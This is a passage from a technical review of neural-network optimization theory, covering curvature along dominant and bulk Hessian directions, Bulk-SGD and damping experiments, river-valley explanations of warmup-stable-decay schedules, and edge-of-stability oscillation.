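Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) had earlier measured both curvature and speed in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*. They first tested single steps during the first six epochs of training on CIFAR-10, with η = 0.01 and batches of 128. They moved the parameters only along the eigenvector with the highest curvature, by a multiple of the ordinary SGD step, and averaged the change in loss over ten batches. In a four-layer convolutional network, a quarter or half of the ordinary step lowered the loss by about 2%. Doubling the step raised the loss by 2.1%, and quadrupling it raised the loss by 11.1%. Results for a ResNet-32 were similar.

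The ordinary step was therefore already close to the largest one that didn't raise the loss along the steepest direction. This fits the spikes that Zhou and colleagues saw at α = 2 and α = 3, since enlarging a step that leaves the loss roughly unchanged along that direction makes the loss rise.

Jastrzębski and colleagues then trained whole networks with Nudged-SGD, which multiplies the learning rate along the top k eigenvectors by α and leaves it unchanged in other directions (γ = 1). They tested α = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5, recomputed the eigenvectors once per epoch, and averaged each result over two runs. The table gives results for ResNet-32 without batch normalization, along with two ordinary SGD runs at other learning rates, with those rates written as multiples of η = 0.01. The researchers approximated the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, from the top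 50 eigenvalues.

| α | γ | Validation accuracy at epoch 50 | Test accuracy | Frobenius norm of the Hessian at the best validation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 69.3% | 87.3% | 1,018 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 69.0% | 87.2% | 931 |
| 1 | 1 | 63.0% | 86.6% | 272 |
| 5 | 1 | 52.3% | 85.5% | 111 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.9% | 86.0% | 678 |
| 10 | 10 | 84.7% | 88.0% | 24 |

Halving both learning rates lowered validation accuracy at epoch 50 by 13 percentage points, while reducing only the dominant rate a hundredfold raised it by 6. This is good evidence that the slowdown at a lower learning rate comes from the lower rate in the bulk subspace. Validation accuracy is an indirect measure of training speed, but the differences are large.

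The table also shows that α affects speed. Damping the dominant part helped, while multiplying it by 5 left a final training loss of 1.17, compared with 0.017 for the baseline. The transformer sweep probably showed so little effect partly because it covered a shorter and later part of training. In the ResNet, the larger α acted from the start and kept the network in much flatter regions.

The effect on curvature is even clearer. With α = 0.01 and K = 20, the sharpness rose to about 8,000, compared with about 150 for ordinary SGD. At this learning rate, the stability threshold is 200 for ordinary GD and 20,000 with damping, so damping let the network enter regions where ordinary GD would have been highly unstable.

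Removing only the movement along the top eigenvector had a similar effect in the convolutional network. When training continued this way from the end of epoch 4, the loss fell about as far as under SGD, but the sharpness was higher. Moving only along that eigenvector lowered the sharpness and raised the loss.

A higher base learning rate removed much of this extra curvature. With η = 0.1, damping still improved accuracy at epoch 50, from 83.2% to about 86%, and sharpness was still higher at first. But the final Frobenius norms were all between 19 and 34, with no clear dependence on α. The size of the steps along the damped directions therefore can't have been the main limit on curvature at the end of those runs. Movement along the next steepest directions, which kept the full learning rate, may have limited it instead.

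### Raising the bulk learning rate

If the dominant directions were the only obstacle to larger steps, removing them should allow a much higher learning rate. Zakarin and Singh tested this by training a network on 5,000 MNIST digits with SGD for 6,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the data, and then switching to Bulk-SGD with a higher learning rate. This switch corresponds to setting α to 0 and γ above 1 in the notation used here.

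The loss immediately fell faster than under SGD at the same raised rate, but training later became unstable. The two stability limits suggest a reason for the delay. With α = 0, only the bulk condition λₖ₊₁ < 2/(γη) remains, and the bulk was flat enough to satisfy it at the time of the switch. Since curvature keeps rising across the spectrum under Bulk-SGD, the condition can fail later even if the learning rate stays fixed.

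The comparison probably overstates the gain in learning speed. Raising SGD's learning rate makes batch noise push the parameters farther up the steep directions, which adds to the loss. Bulk-SGD keeps the displacement along those directions fixed at its earlier, smaller size. Some of the early difference in loss may therefore come from extra noise in the SGD run rather than faster progress along the bulk. Lowering both learning rates again before comparing the losses would help separate the two effects.

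Zakarin and Singh also trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, scaling the dominant and bulk parts of the step separately over a grid of values. Their two factors divide the step, so a dominant factor of 10 means α = 0.1, and a bulk factor of 0.5 means γ = 2. They recomputed the projector every 100 steps. Training diverged for some combinations of factors.

Among the runs that didn't diverge, larger γ consistently went with lower training loss. This extends the transformer result to another dataset and to squared-error loss. But the best test accuracy came from runs where α was large relative to γ. Zakarin and Singh conclude that the bulk part speeds up training while the dominant part helps the network generalize to new images.

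The grid doesn't establish that second conclusion. With only 5,000 training images, a network can easily fit details that don't carry over to new images. All the runs had the same number of steps, so runs with a smaller γ also fit the training data less, much as if training had stopped early. Comparing test accuracy at equal training loss would show whether the dominant part has a benefit of its own. Some runs with relatively more bulk movement also had competitive test accuracy.

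In contrast, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that damping the dominant part slightly raised test accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with data augmentation, even though it led to sharper solutions. They found little or no difference on FashionMNIST and a set of film reviews. The effect of the dominant part on test accuracy therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the learning rate, while the effect of the bulk part on training loss is much more consistent.

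### Damping and removal

The experiments appear to conflict on stability. Damping the dominant part made training smoother in the transformer, but removing it made training unstable in Zakarin and Singh's networks. The experimental designs differ in several ways.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Jastrzębski and colleagues | Zakarin and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two-layer transformer | ResNet-32 and a small convolutional network | small fully connected and convolutional networks |
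| Smallest α | 0.1 in the sweep, 0 in separate runs | 0.01 in full training runs | 0 |
| Dominant directions | 2 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 |
| Base learning rate | 0.03 | mainly 0.01, also 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Start of scaling | step 4,000 | first step | first step, or step 6,000 |
| End of run | 99% training accuracy, by about step 8,000 | after more than 100 epochs | about 20,000 steps |
| Effect of a small or zero α | fewer loss spikes | faster training, much higher sharpness | rising sharpness, instability at larger learning rates |

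The difference between a small α and zero could explain this. With α = 0.1, the gradient still pulls the parameters back along the steepest directions, but more slowly. If the sharpness passes 2/(αη), the parameters start to oscillate, which can push the sharpness down again. With α = 0, the parameters never move along the steepest directions, so there is no such limit.

Jastrzębski and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With α = 0.01 and K = 20, the sharpness reached about 8,000, but the Frobenius norm at the end point was only about 1,100. Since the largest eigenvalue can't exceed the Frobenius norm, the sharpness must have fallen to about 1,100 or less. Under Zakarin and Singh's Bulk-SGD, the sharpness kept rising. However, the ResNet runs also lowered the learning rate when progress stalled, and the two studies used different networks, so the contrast can't be attributed to α alone.

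Setting α to zero does not by itself cause instability. Zhou and colleagues also ran their transformer with α = 0 and γ = 1, using two different estimates of the dominant subspace, and both runs trained successfully. They avoided values of α near zero in later experiments because an inexact projector would also suppress useful movement in other directions.

The evidence for step size is stronger, because Zakarin and Singh varied it within a single design. Their fully connected network trained poorly at η = 0.05 and 0.1 but not at 0.01. A larger η lowers the bulk limit, so a smaller rise in curvature is enough to cross it. The transformer's η of 0.03 falls between these values. Only two directions were removed in that experiment, so the weights still moved along the third steepest direction at the full learning rate and could respond to rising curvature.

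The length of the run could explain the instability that appeared some time after the switch at step 6,000, but not the early divergence of the runs that started with Bulk-SGD. Using Bulk-SGD from the first step is a more likely cause of that divergence, since the Hessian changes quickly at the beginning of training and an outdated projector is more likely to miss a steep direction. Jastrzębski and colleagues did train successfully from the first step while recomputing the eigenvectors only once per epoch, but they used a small learning rate in most runs and never set α to zero in full training runs.

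The two findings may also reflect the same process at different times. Damping immediately reduces oscillation, which smooths the loss curve, but it also weakens the restraint on curvature, so sharpness rises and training moves closer to instability. A short run at a modest learning rate would mainly show the smoother loss, while a long run at a high learning rate would show both effects. This explanation is also consistent with the success of bulk-only averaging in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, where the workers could still move along the steep directions between synchronizations.

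### A more decisive sweep

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary α across runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same sequence of batches. With γ fixed at 1, they should test α = 0 and several small values, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The runs should continue well past the point where Bulk-SGD becomes unstable at a high learning rate. Repeating the sweep at two or three values of η, and from an early and a late checkpoint, would test whether the results depend on step size and on when the rescaling starts.

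The key measurements at each α are the sharpness λ₁ and the first bulk eigenvalue λₖ₊₁. The products αηλ₁ and γηλₖ₊₁ show how close each subspace is to its stability limit of 2. If the dominant part only restricts the step size, λ₁ should follow much the same path at every α for which training is stable. If it also restrains curvature, λ₁ should reach higher values at smaller α. If training at α = 0 eventually becomes unstable because that restraint is gone, the instability should begin when γηλₖ₊₁ reaches about 2.

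Recomputing the projector at every step in some runs and every ten steps in others would show how much of the instability comes from estimation errors. Damping the next k eigenvectors instead of the first k would show whether the restraint on curvature comes specifically from the steepest directions. The fairest way to compare speed is to run full-batch GD briefly with a small step size from each checkpoint and then measure the loss, because this removes most of the temporary loss that batch noise adds along the steep directions. Bulk-SGD checkpoints would also need this step, since Bulk-SGD leaves existing displacements along those directions in place.

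## Theory: gradient noise in steep and flat directions

Song and colleagues found that small steps within the dominant subspace did not train the network, even though the gradient under SGD lies almost entirely in that subspace. This is surprising because a sufficiently short step against the gradient lowers the loss. Switching off the batch noise made the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace vanish at once, which suggests that noise causes the alignment. A loss with two parameters is enough to show how noise can make the gradient point mostly along directions that yield no lasting progress.

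### A quadratic with noisy gradients

Song and colleagues treat their quadratic, L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²), as the average of two losses, as if the training set held two examples:

ℓ₁ = L + 100xy and ℓ₂ = L − 100xy

At each step, SGD picks one of the two at random and follows its gradient with η = 0.0001. The extra terms cancel in the average, so they have no effect on full-batch GD. If s is +1 when SGD picks ℓ₁ and −1 when it picks ℓ₂, the updates are

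xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ − 0.01s yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = 0.9999yₜ − 0.01s xₜ

Song and colleagues simulated this model and found alignment near 1 under SGD and near 0 under GD. The averages below are calculated from the two update equations, not taken from their paper.

When we square the first equation and take the average, the cross term disappears because s is random. Each step therefore multiplies the mean square of x by 0.81 and adds 0.0001y². Within a few dozen steps, while y has hardly changed, the shrinkage and the noise balance, and the mean square of x is 0.0001y²/0.19, or about 0.000526y².

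| | Steep direction, x | Flat direction, y |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1000 | 1 |
| Typical distance from the minimum | 0.023y | y |
| Typical gradient of L | 23y | y |
| Average remaining loss | 0.26y² | 0.50y² |

The parameters stay very close to the minimum along x, but because the curvature there is 1000, the typical (root-mean-square) gradient along x is still 23 times as large as the one along y. The alignment is about 0.999, although two thirds of the remaining loss lies along y.

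A step along x does not change the loss on average. The first-order term, η times the squared gradient, lowers the loss by 0.0526y², and the second-order term, half the curvature times the squared length of the step, raises it by the same amount. The two must cancel because the mean square of x has stopped changing. About 95% of the second-order term comes from the noise in the current batch. Each step therefore undoes part of the displacement that earlier batches caused and adds a new one. Dom-SGD keeps repeating this with y fixed, so its loss does not fall on average.

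Movement along y is also noisy. The random part of a typical step is about 0.00023y, more than twice the systematic part of 0.0001y. But the systematic parts all point the same way, while the random parts mostly cancel. Over 10,000 steps, the systematic parts shrink y by a factor of e, and the random parts shift it by at most about 2% of its starting value.

The model reproduces the failure of Dom-SGD but only part of the success of Bulk-SGD. Bulk-SGD freezes x at its value at the switch, so the loss from x stays fixed, at an average of about 0.26 times the squared starting y. Under SGD, this loss shrinks with y because the noise along x is proportional to y. Over 10,000 steps, SGD lowers the average total loss from 0.76 to 0.10 times the squared starting y, while Bulk-SGD lowers it only to 0.33.

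Weaker noise brings the model closer to the experiments, in which Bulk-SGD matched SGD. On this quadratic, the ratio of the loss along x to the loss along y equals the squared ratio of the two gradients, divided by 1000. An alignment of 0.95, at which Song and colleagues switched optimizers, therefore corresponds to a loss along x that is less than 1% of the loss along y. Replacing 100xy with 30xy still gives an alignment of about 0.99, but the loss that Bulk-SGD leaves frozen falls to about 5% of the starting loss along y.

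The same balance holds for any direction with curvature λ and gradient-noise variance σ², provided the run is long enough for it to settle. The mean squared displacement is

ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

Multiplying the stationary variance of the parameter by λ² gives the mean squared gradient, which grows with the curvature. Multiplying the variance by ½λ gives the average loss, which is close to ησ²/4 when ηλ is small. Noise of equal strength therefore raises the average loss by about the same amount in a steep direction as in a flat one, but it produces a much larger gradient in the steep direction.

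### The largest useful step in each subspace

Deng and colleagues extend this reasoning to quadratics with any number of directions. Let cᵢ be the distance from the minimum along eigenvector uᵢ, and σᵢ² the noise variance along it. One SGD step along uᵢ changes the expected loss by

−ηλᵢ²cᵢ² + ½η²(λᵢ³cᵢ² + λᵢσᵢ²)

The first term is the reduction from moving down the slope. The second is the cost of moving a finite distance, part of it in a random direction. Summing over all the directions in a subspace S, the expected loss falls only if η is below

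η_S = 2 Σ λᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ³cᵢ² + Σ λᵢσᵢ²)

The introduction to their paper has λᵢ⁴ instead of λᵢ³ in the denominator of this formula. This is a misprint, since the derivation requires λᵢ³ and their Theorem 10 has λᵢ³.

Without noise, the learning-rate limit for a single direction is 2/λ; with noise, it also depends on how far the parameters are from the minimum. On Song and colleagues' quadratic at the starting point (1, 1), the limit along x is about 0.00198, roughly twenty times the learning rate, so steps along x lower the expected loss substantially. Once x has settled, its limit has dropped to 0.0001, exactly the learning rate in use, while the limit along y is about 0.32. For any η between these two limits, a step along x, the dominant direction, then raises the expected loss, and a step along y, the bulk direction, lowers it. The falling limit along x also fits the brief early progress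 of Dom-SGD in Zakarin and Singh's network.

Deng and colleagues prove that the dominant limit is lower than the bulk limit whenever alignment is below a critical value, and that this value approaches 1 as the gap between dominant and bulk curvature grows. How close it gets to 1 also depends on the gradient's size. Near the end of training, when the gradient is small, the noise can outweigh the bulk slope too, and the bulk limit may fall below the dominant one. Their explanation for the success of Bulk-SGD therefore applies only while substantial loss remains.

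### When alignment rises and falls

A related calculation gives the step size at which alignment starts to increase. After one step, the expected squared gradient in subspace S equals its current value multiplied by

1 − 2ηa_S + η²b_S

where a_S = Σλᵢ³cᵢ² / Σλᵢ²cᵢ² and b_S = (Σλᵢ⁴cᵢ² + Σλᵢ²σᵢ²) / Σλᵢ²cᵢ². Alignment rises if this factor is larger for the dominant subspace (D) than for the bulk (B). When b_D is larger than b_B, that happens above the critical step size

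η* = 2(a_D − a_B) / (b_D − b_B)

On the noisy quadratic, η* is about 0.002 at the start, far above the learning rate of 0.0001, so alignment falls. As x shrinks, the noise term in b_D grows relative to the rest and η* falls too, reaching 0.0001 when x settles. (The theorems concern the limit of very many dimensions, where random fluctuations average out, so two dimensions can only illustrate them.)

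When alignment is very high, the expected alignment falls at any step size, because the bulk part of the gradient is so small that almost any noise increases its share. With a large enough step size, alignment therefore fluctuates within a band, tending to rise when it is below the band and fall when it is above. If m is the ratio λₖ/λₖ₊₁, the upper edge of the band is within a constant times 1/m² of full alignment, so the band approaches 1 as m grows.

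Deng and colleagues prove that SGD with a constant step size, started far from the minimum, goes through two phases. Alignment first falls, for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the initial squared displacement in the dominant subspace. It later settles at a level that depends on the eigenvalues, the noise and the step size. They simulated this on quadratics with 500 dimensions, 50 of them dominant, for 30,000 steps at η = 0.003, with m ranging from 5 to 500. In every run, alignment fell briefly and then rose, and it ended closer to 1 for larger m.

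These results assume a fixed quadratic loss whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, whereas a network's Hessian changes during training and has many negative eigenvalues. They also assume that the dimension of the dominant subspace grows in proportion to the total number of dimensions, but a ten-class network has about ten dominant directions regardless of how many parameters it has.

The prediction depends on the second assumption. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and η is small, the final squared alignment is the sum of the dominant eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Suppose 10 dominant directions have curvature 50 and 200,000 bulk directions have curvature 0.001. The sums are 500 and 200, so the final squared alignment is only 0.71 (a length ratio of about 0.85), even though the dominant curvature is 50,000 times the bulk curvature. With 50 dominant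 and 450 bulk directions at the same curvatures, the squared alignment would be 0.9998.

The noise in real networks is larger in the steep directions, which raises the alignment again. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, the formula uses squared eigenvalues, and the ten dominant directions account for more than 99.99% of the total. The theory is therefore compatible with high alignment in networks, but a large curvature gap doesn't guarantee it.

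### A river at the bottom of a valley

The results above assume a constant learning rate. On the noisy quadratic, halving η brings η below the dominant limit, so steps along x become useful again. Within a few dozen steps, the loss along x falls from 0.26y² to 0.13y² and settles again. Progress along y is half as fast.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, use this trade-off to explain the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule for training language models. WSD raises the learning rate over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of training, and then lowers it quickly. During the constant phase, the loss stays higher than under the more common cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually. The loss then drops sharply during the decay, often ending lower than under cosine.

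In the river valley model of the loss, the river is a curve along the valley floor on which the gradient always points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. The loss is the sum of a river component, which depends on how far downstream the parameters are, and a hill component, which depends on how far up the valley sides they are. A high learning rate moves the parameters downstream faster but also makes them bounce higher up the sides. Decaying the learning rate at the end of training removes the bouncing, so the loss falls to reflect the progress made downstream.

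Wen and colleagues make strict formal assumptions: the river is one-dimensional, with curvature between −γ_flat and γ_flat, every other direction has curvature above γ + 4γ_flat, and the river's direction turns slowly. Under these assumptions, they prove that full-batch GD with a small enough η stays near the river and, after k steps, has moved about as far along it as gradient flow would in time ηk. For SGD, they also assume that the river is straight and that the noise acts only in the steep directions.

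Under these assumptions, the expected loss after k steps is approximately the loss at the corresponding point on the river plus a hill component proportional to (d − 1)ησ², where d is the number of parameters. The theorem gives the hill component a coefficient of ½. For a straight valley with quadratic sides, the balance worked out above gives ¼, which also matches the starting value in the theorem on the decay phase. The argument depends only on the hill component being proportional to η.

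If the river is straight and has constant slope g, the river component of the loss falls by about ηg² per step, while the hill component adds a one-time increase of about (d − 1)ησ²/4. Both are proportional to η, so of two runs with different learning rates, the one with the higher rate has higher loss until about step (d − 1)σ²/(4g²) and lower loss afterwards. With strong noise and a gentle slope, reaching that step can take longer than the whole training run, and the advantage of the higher rate then appears only after the learning rate is decayed.

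For the decay phase, they derive the schedule that reduces the hill component fastest on a quadratic:

ηₙ = η / (2 + nηγ)

where n counts the steps since the decay began. The hill component falls in proportion to ηₙ. Cutting it to a tenth takes 18/(ηγ) steps, and during that time the parameters move only about an eighth as far downstream as they would have at the constant rate. It therefore pays to decay late and quickly.

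The theorems assume one flat direction and d − 1 steep ones, whereas Hessian measurements of networks show a few steep directions and a vast number of nearly flat ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that their analysis extends to a river with many dimensions, but leave the proof to future work. *Through the River* (2025) treats the river valley and Song and colleagues' "ill-conditioned valley" as versions of one hypothesis. That is reasonable for the general picture, but the theorems do not yet cover a bulk with many nearly flat directions.

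### Evidence from language models

To look for the valley, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between its parameters after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would across a valley. In a second run, they decayed the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from the parameters before the decay to those after it.

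This is indirect evidence for the theory. If two points are displaced randomly and independently from the floor of a quadratic bowl, their midpoint has, on average, half their loss above the floor. The lower loss at the midpoint therefore suggests that some of the loss comes from displacements that averaging can cancel, but it does not show which Hessian directions those displacements lie in.

To explain where the valley comes from, Wen and colleagues use a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the optimum, the total curvature of the loss for one city is 1 − ΣPⱼ², where Pⱼ is the probability of name j. This curvature is near 0 for a city whose residents all share one name and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names. Predictable facts thus correspond to flat directions and unpredictable choices to steep ones.

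They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences from the toy language, with either a constant or a decaying learning rate. Decay helped more for cities with less predictable names (rank correlation of 0.388). For the most predictable cities, the constant rate gave a slightly lower loss, as the theory suggests.

The theory also led to a new schedule. To resume training, standard WSD returns to the checkpoint from before the decay. Since the decay phase also moves the parameters downstream, Wen and colleagues instead continued from the decayed model at the full learning rate. On models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the new schedule generally did slightly better than WSD with the same total computation. Its loss was within 0.006 of the loss from separate cosine runs tuned for each training length.

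Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) tested this picture more directly in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, comparing a language model with 160 million parameters and a convolutional network with 334,000, both trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Both networks showed the dip between constant-phase checkpoints and the smooth descent during decay, so the pattern isn't specific to language models.

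They also used the Hessian, H, to compare curvature before and after the learning rate began to decay. From checkpoints in each period, just before and just after that point, they extracted the main direction of movement, v, and computed the length of Hv at the point where the decay began. Hv was longer for the direction after the decay began in both networks, so the parameters moved along more strongly curved directions once the learning rate began to fall, as the river-valley account predicts. But Hv can be long even if v lies mostly in the bulk. If a unit vector v has only 1% of its squared length along a direction of curvature 100, the length of Hv is at least 10.

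In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss of a 210-million-parameter transformer around points in the decay phase. One axis ran from the model before the decay to the final model, and the other followed ten optimizer steps from the current point. The plots show a valley along the first axis at the start of the decay, which becomes less distinct later. The ten-step direction was nearly perpendicular to the first axis, but this alone is weak evidence because most pairs of directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

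Their measurements of averaged models are more informative. They ran each decay schedule with nine different orderings of the same data, then compared the average loss of the nine resulting models with the loss of a single model made by averaging their parameters. Schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer produced a larger gap between these two losses and a lower loss for the averaged model. This is what one would expect if a high learning rate produces more progress along the valley and more random displacement up its sides, since averaging keeps the progress and cancels much of the displacement.

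Changing the batch size B is another way to test this. The variance of the batch gradient is inversely proportional to B, so the hill component should depend on η/B, where η is the learning rate. Raising the batch size late in training should then reduce the loss in much the same way as decaying the learning rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, derived the same ratio for SGD with a fixed rescaling of the gradient and found that the two methods performed comparably on language models. They also found that smaller batches led to wider valleys, which a valley of fixed shape can't explain.

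If a valley's width changes along the river, noise across the valley can push the parameters along it. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses the toy loss c(y) + ½a(y)x², where y is the position along the river, x is the displacement across the valley, and a(y) is the steepness of the sides. The gradient along y is c′(y) + ½a′(y)x², and its second term pushes y towards flatter stretches whenever x is not zero. If noise keeps x² near its settled value of about ησ²/(2a), where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, the push is the same as from an extra loss term of (ησ²/4) ln a(y).

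Noise in the steep directions therefore has a lasting effect on curvature, even though it produces no lasting progress along x. This is also consistent with Jastrzębski and colleagues' damping experiments, in which networks became much sharper when the dominant learning rate was multiplied by a small α. In the toy loss, this reduces the settled x² by about the same factor, which weakens the push towards flatter regions. However, the toy loss doesn't explain why Bulk-SGD raises sharpness, because freezing x at a typical value leaves the push in place.

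The original theorem for GD also required η to be below γ/(2γ_max²), where γ_max is the largest curvature. If γ_max is 200 times γ, this limit is 800 times lower than the usual 2/γ_max, so the theorem did not cover the high learning rates it was meant to explain. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to about 2/γ_max for a river that is flat and turns slowly.

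They also proved that momentum raises the largest stable η further, by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for β = 0.9. Their version of momentum averages past gradients instead of adding them up, so at a fixed η it hardly changes the speed along the river, the flat direction. Momentum helps by allowing a larger η. In their experiment with SGD at η = 1, a 20-million-parameter language model diverged without momentum but trained well with β = 0.9 or 0.95. At η = 0.1, changing β from 0.9 to 0.95 made little difference.

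A rival explanation of WSD does not assume a valley. Belloni and colleagues cite a finding by Schaipp and colleagues that the loss curves of language models closely follow a theoretical bound for SGD on convex problems, which does not require separating steep directions from flat ones. Belloni and colleagues tested a weaker form of convexity along their training runs, which requires the downhill direction at each checkpoint to point at least partly towards the final parameters. This condition held in nearly all cases.

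The two explanations can both be true, since a straight valley with quadratic sides is convex. The sharp drop in loss during decay does not by itself favour the river-valley explanation. The Hessian measurements and the averaging results are better evidence for it, because they concern the directions and displacements it describes.

### When steep directions carry the signal

Learning in the dominant subspace is compatible with all of these models, and has been proved to occur for some problems. *High-Dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2024) studies classification when the examples of each class are scattered randomly around a class mean. The first model it considers is a single-layer classifier with one weight vector per class, trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. SGD uses each example only once, with a step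 size of order 1/d, where d is now the number of input features.

They prove that after a number of steps proportional to d, each class's weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of the corresponding block of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes. The error shrinks as the clouds become tighter. This alignment is stronger than the one Gur-Ari and colleagues measured. Weights accumulate all past updates, so noise that cancels from step to step cannot produce this alignment.

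The directions that separate the classes are also the steep ones, because the k class means dominate both the gradient and the Hessian. For an input Y, the gradient for class c is (q_c − 1)Y if c is the correct class and q_cY otherwise, where q_c is the predicted probability. The corresponding Hessian block is the average of q_c(1 − q_c)YYᵀ. Averaged over many examples, the random parts of Y largely cancel in the gradient and add only a little curvature in each direction, so most of what remains in both comes from the class means.

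The second model is a two-layer network for a problem that no single-layer classifier can solve. The data form four clouds in two opposite pairs, and each pair is one class. The alignment occurs separately in each layer. In the second layer of a wide network, the outlier eigenvalues are absent at first and separate from the bulk only during training. Alignment doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the task, because SGD sometimes settles on a poor classifier whose weights still align with the outlier directions, although there are fewer such directions in that case.

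The theorem is consistent with the Bulk-SGD experiments, because the mixture models leave out most of what a deep network has left to learn later in training. Once the classifier has found the class means, it has nothing else to learn from the data. A network trained on photographs can keep lowering its loss by learning finer distinctions within and between classes, and these may correspond to much flatter directions. Song and colleagues also point out that in the mixture models, alignment should occur even under GD with small steps, but in their networks it soon fell to near 0.

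The theorem is most relevant to the start of training, when the network has not yet learned the broad differences between classes. At that stage, moving along the class directions lowers the loss a lot, which is consistent with the short early period when Dom-SGD still makes progress. With cross-entropy, these directions can flatten as the network learns, because the factor q_c(1 − q_c) falls from 0.25 when the prediction is evenly balanced to about 0.01 when the network is 99% sure. A direction that was steep and useful early on can therefore become part of the bulk later.

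## Theory: oscillation at the limit of stability

Batch noise can't explain every case of alignment. Song and colleagues ran full-batch GD, which has no batch noise, and found that the gradient aligned with the dominant subspace as soon as sharpness reached 2/η. They attribute this to feedback between the parameters' oscillation and the curvature of the loss. The same feedback could explain why sharpness rises when an experimenter removes the dominant part of each step.

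### Sharpness rises to the threshold and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small η, sharpness rose through almost all of training, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, sharpness reached the threshold of 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the top eigenvector. The oscillations grew until, after about 215 steps, they made the loss jump. The loss then resumed falling, though unevenly, while sharpness hovered around 200.

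In another run, the learning rate dropped from 0.01 to 0.0067 at step 6,000, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new threshold, so the larger step size had been limiting it.

The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, in networks with batch normalization and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. The next few eigenvalues also rose and levelled off near 2/η. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, when the network's predictions had become confident. The cause of progressive sharpening is still unclear, and the theories below assume it occurs.

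Training can be very slow if the learning rate is small enough to keep sharpness below the threshold throughout. For a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, sharpness under near-exact gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, GD would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, training finished in 329 steps.

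### How oscillation lowers sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why GD doesn't diverge. They start from a point where sharpness is exactly 2/η and track two numbers: x, the displacement from that point along the top eigenvector u, and y, the sharpness minus 2/η. Write ∇S for the gradient of the sharpness, which points in the direction where sharpness rises fastest. Two constants then describe the landscape:

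α = −∇L · ∇S and β = ‖∇S‖²

If α is positive, moving downhill on the loss also moves uphill on sharpness.

While x is small, each GD step raises the sharpness by about ηα. This is progressive sharpening.

Once sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows. If the sharpness is 2/η + y with y > 0, each step multiplies the displacement x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy), so x changes sign and increases in magnitude.

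When x is large, the gradient at the displaced point contains a significant term, ½x²∇S, which comes from the third derivatives of the loss and is absent in a quadratic. Since x is squared, this term has the same sign on both sides of the valley. The movements along u cancel from one step to the next, but the movements against ∇S add up and reduce the sharpness.

When sharpness drops below 2/η, y is negative and x shrinks. The push fades with it, progressive sharpening takes over again, and the cycle restarts. Together, the two updates are approximately

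xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

The table shows the values these equations give for η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, starting from x = 0.001 and y = 0. The last column is x²/η, the loss that the displacement adds.

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 200.0 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 209.9 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0058 | 219.0 | 0.0033 |
| 24 | 0.0119 | 220.5 | 0.0141 |
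| 31 | 0.0306 | 194.8 | 0.0938 |
| 37 | 0.0072 | 169.6 | 0.0052 |
| 45 | 0.0005 | 176.6 | 0.00003 |

Sharpness rises by nearly 1 per step until the size of x passes √(2α/β), which is 0.01 here. Sharpness then falls by as much as 8 per step. The loss spikes at step 31, seven steps after sharpness peaks, so measuring sharpness only at the spike would give a value below the threshold. Sharpness returns to 200 at about step 69.

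If we keep iterating with these settings, the cycles get larger. In networks, however, Damian and colleagues found that the oscillation settled after a few cycles at a nearly constant size of √(2α/β), with sharpness at 2/η. Their full equations, which let the effect of each push change over time, matched the loss, the sharpness and the path of GD in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. The formal proof is narrower because it assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold and covers only on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, which is about 10 in the example.

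### An aligned gradient with progress elsewhere

The settled state produces alignment even without noise. In the example, the gradient along u has length 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the rest of the gradient has length 0.1, the alignment is about 0.999. The parameters only jump between +0.01 and −0.01 along u, but the rest of the gradient can move them steadily in one direction, by as much as 1 after 1,000 steps of length 0.001.

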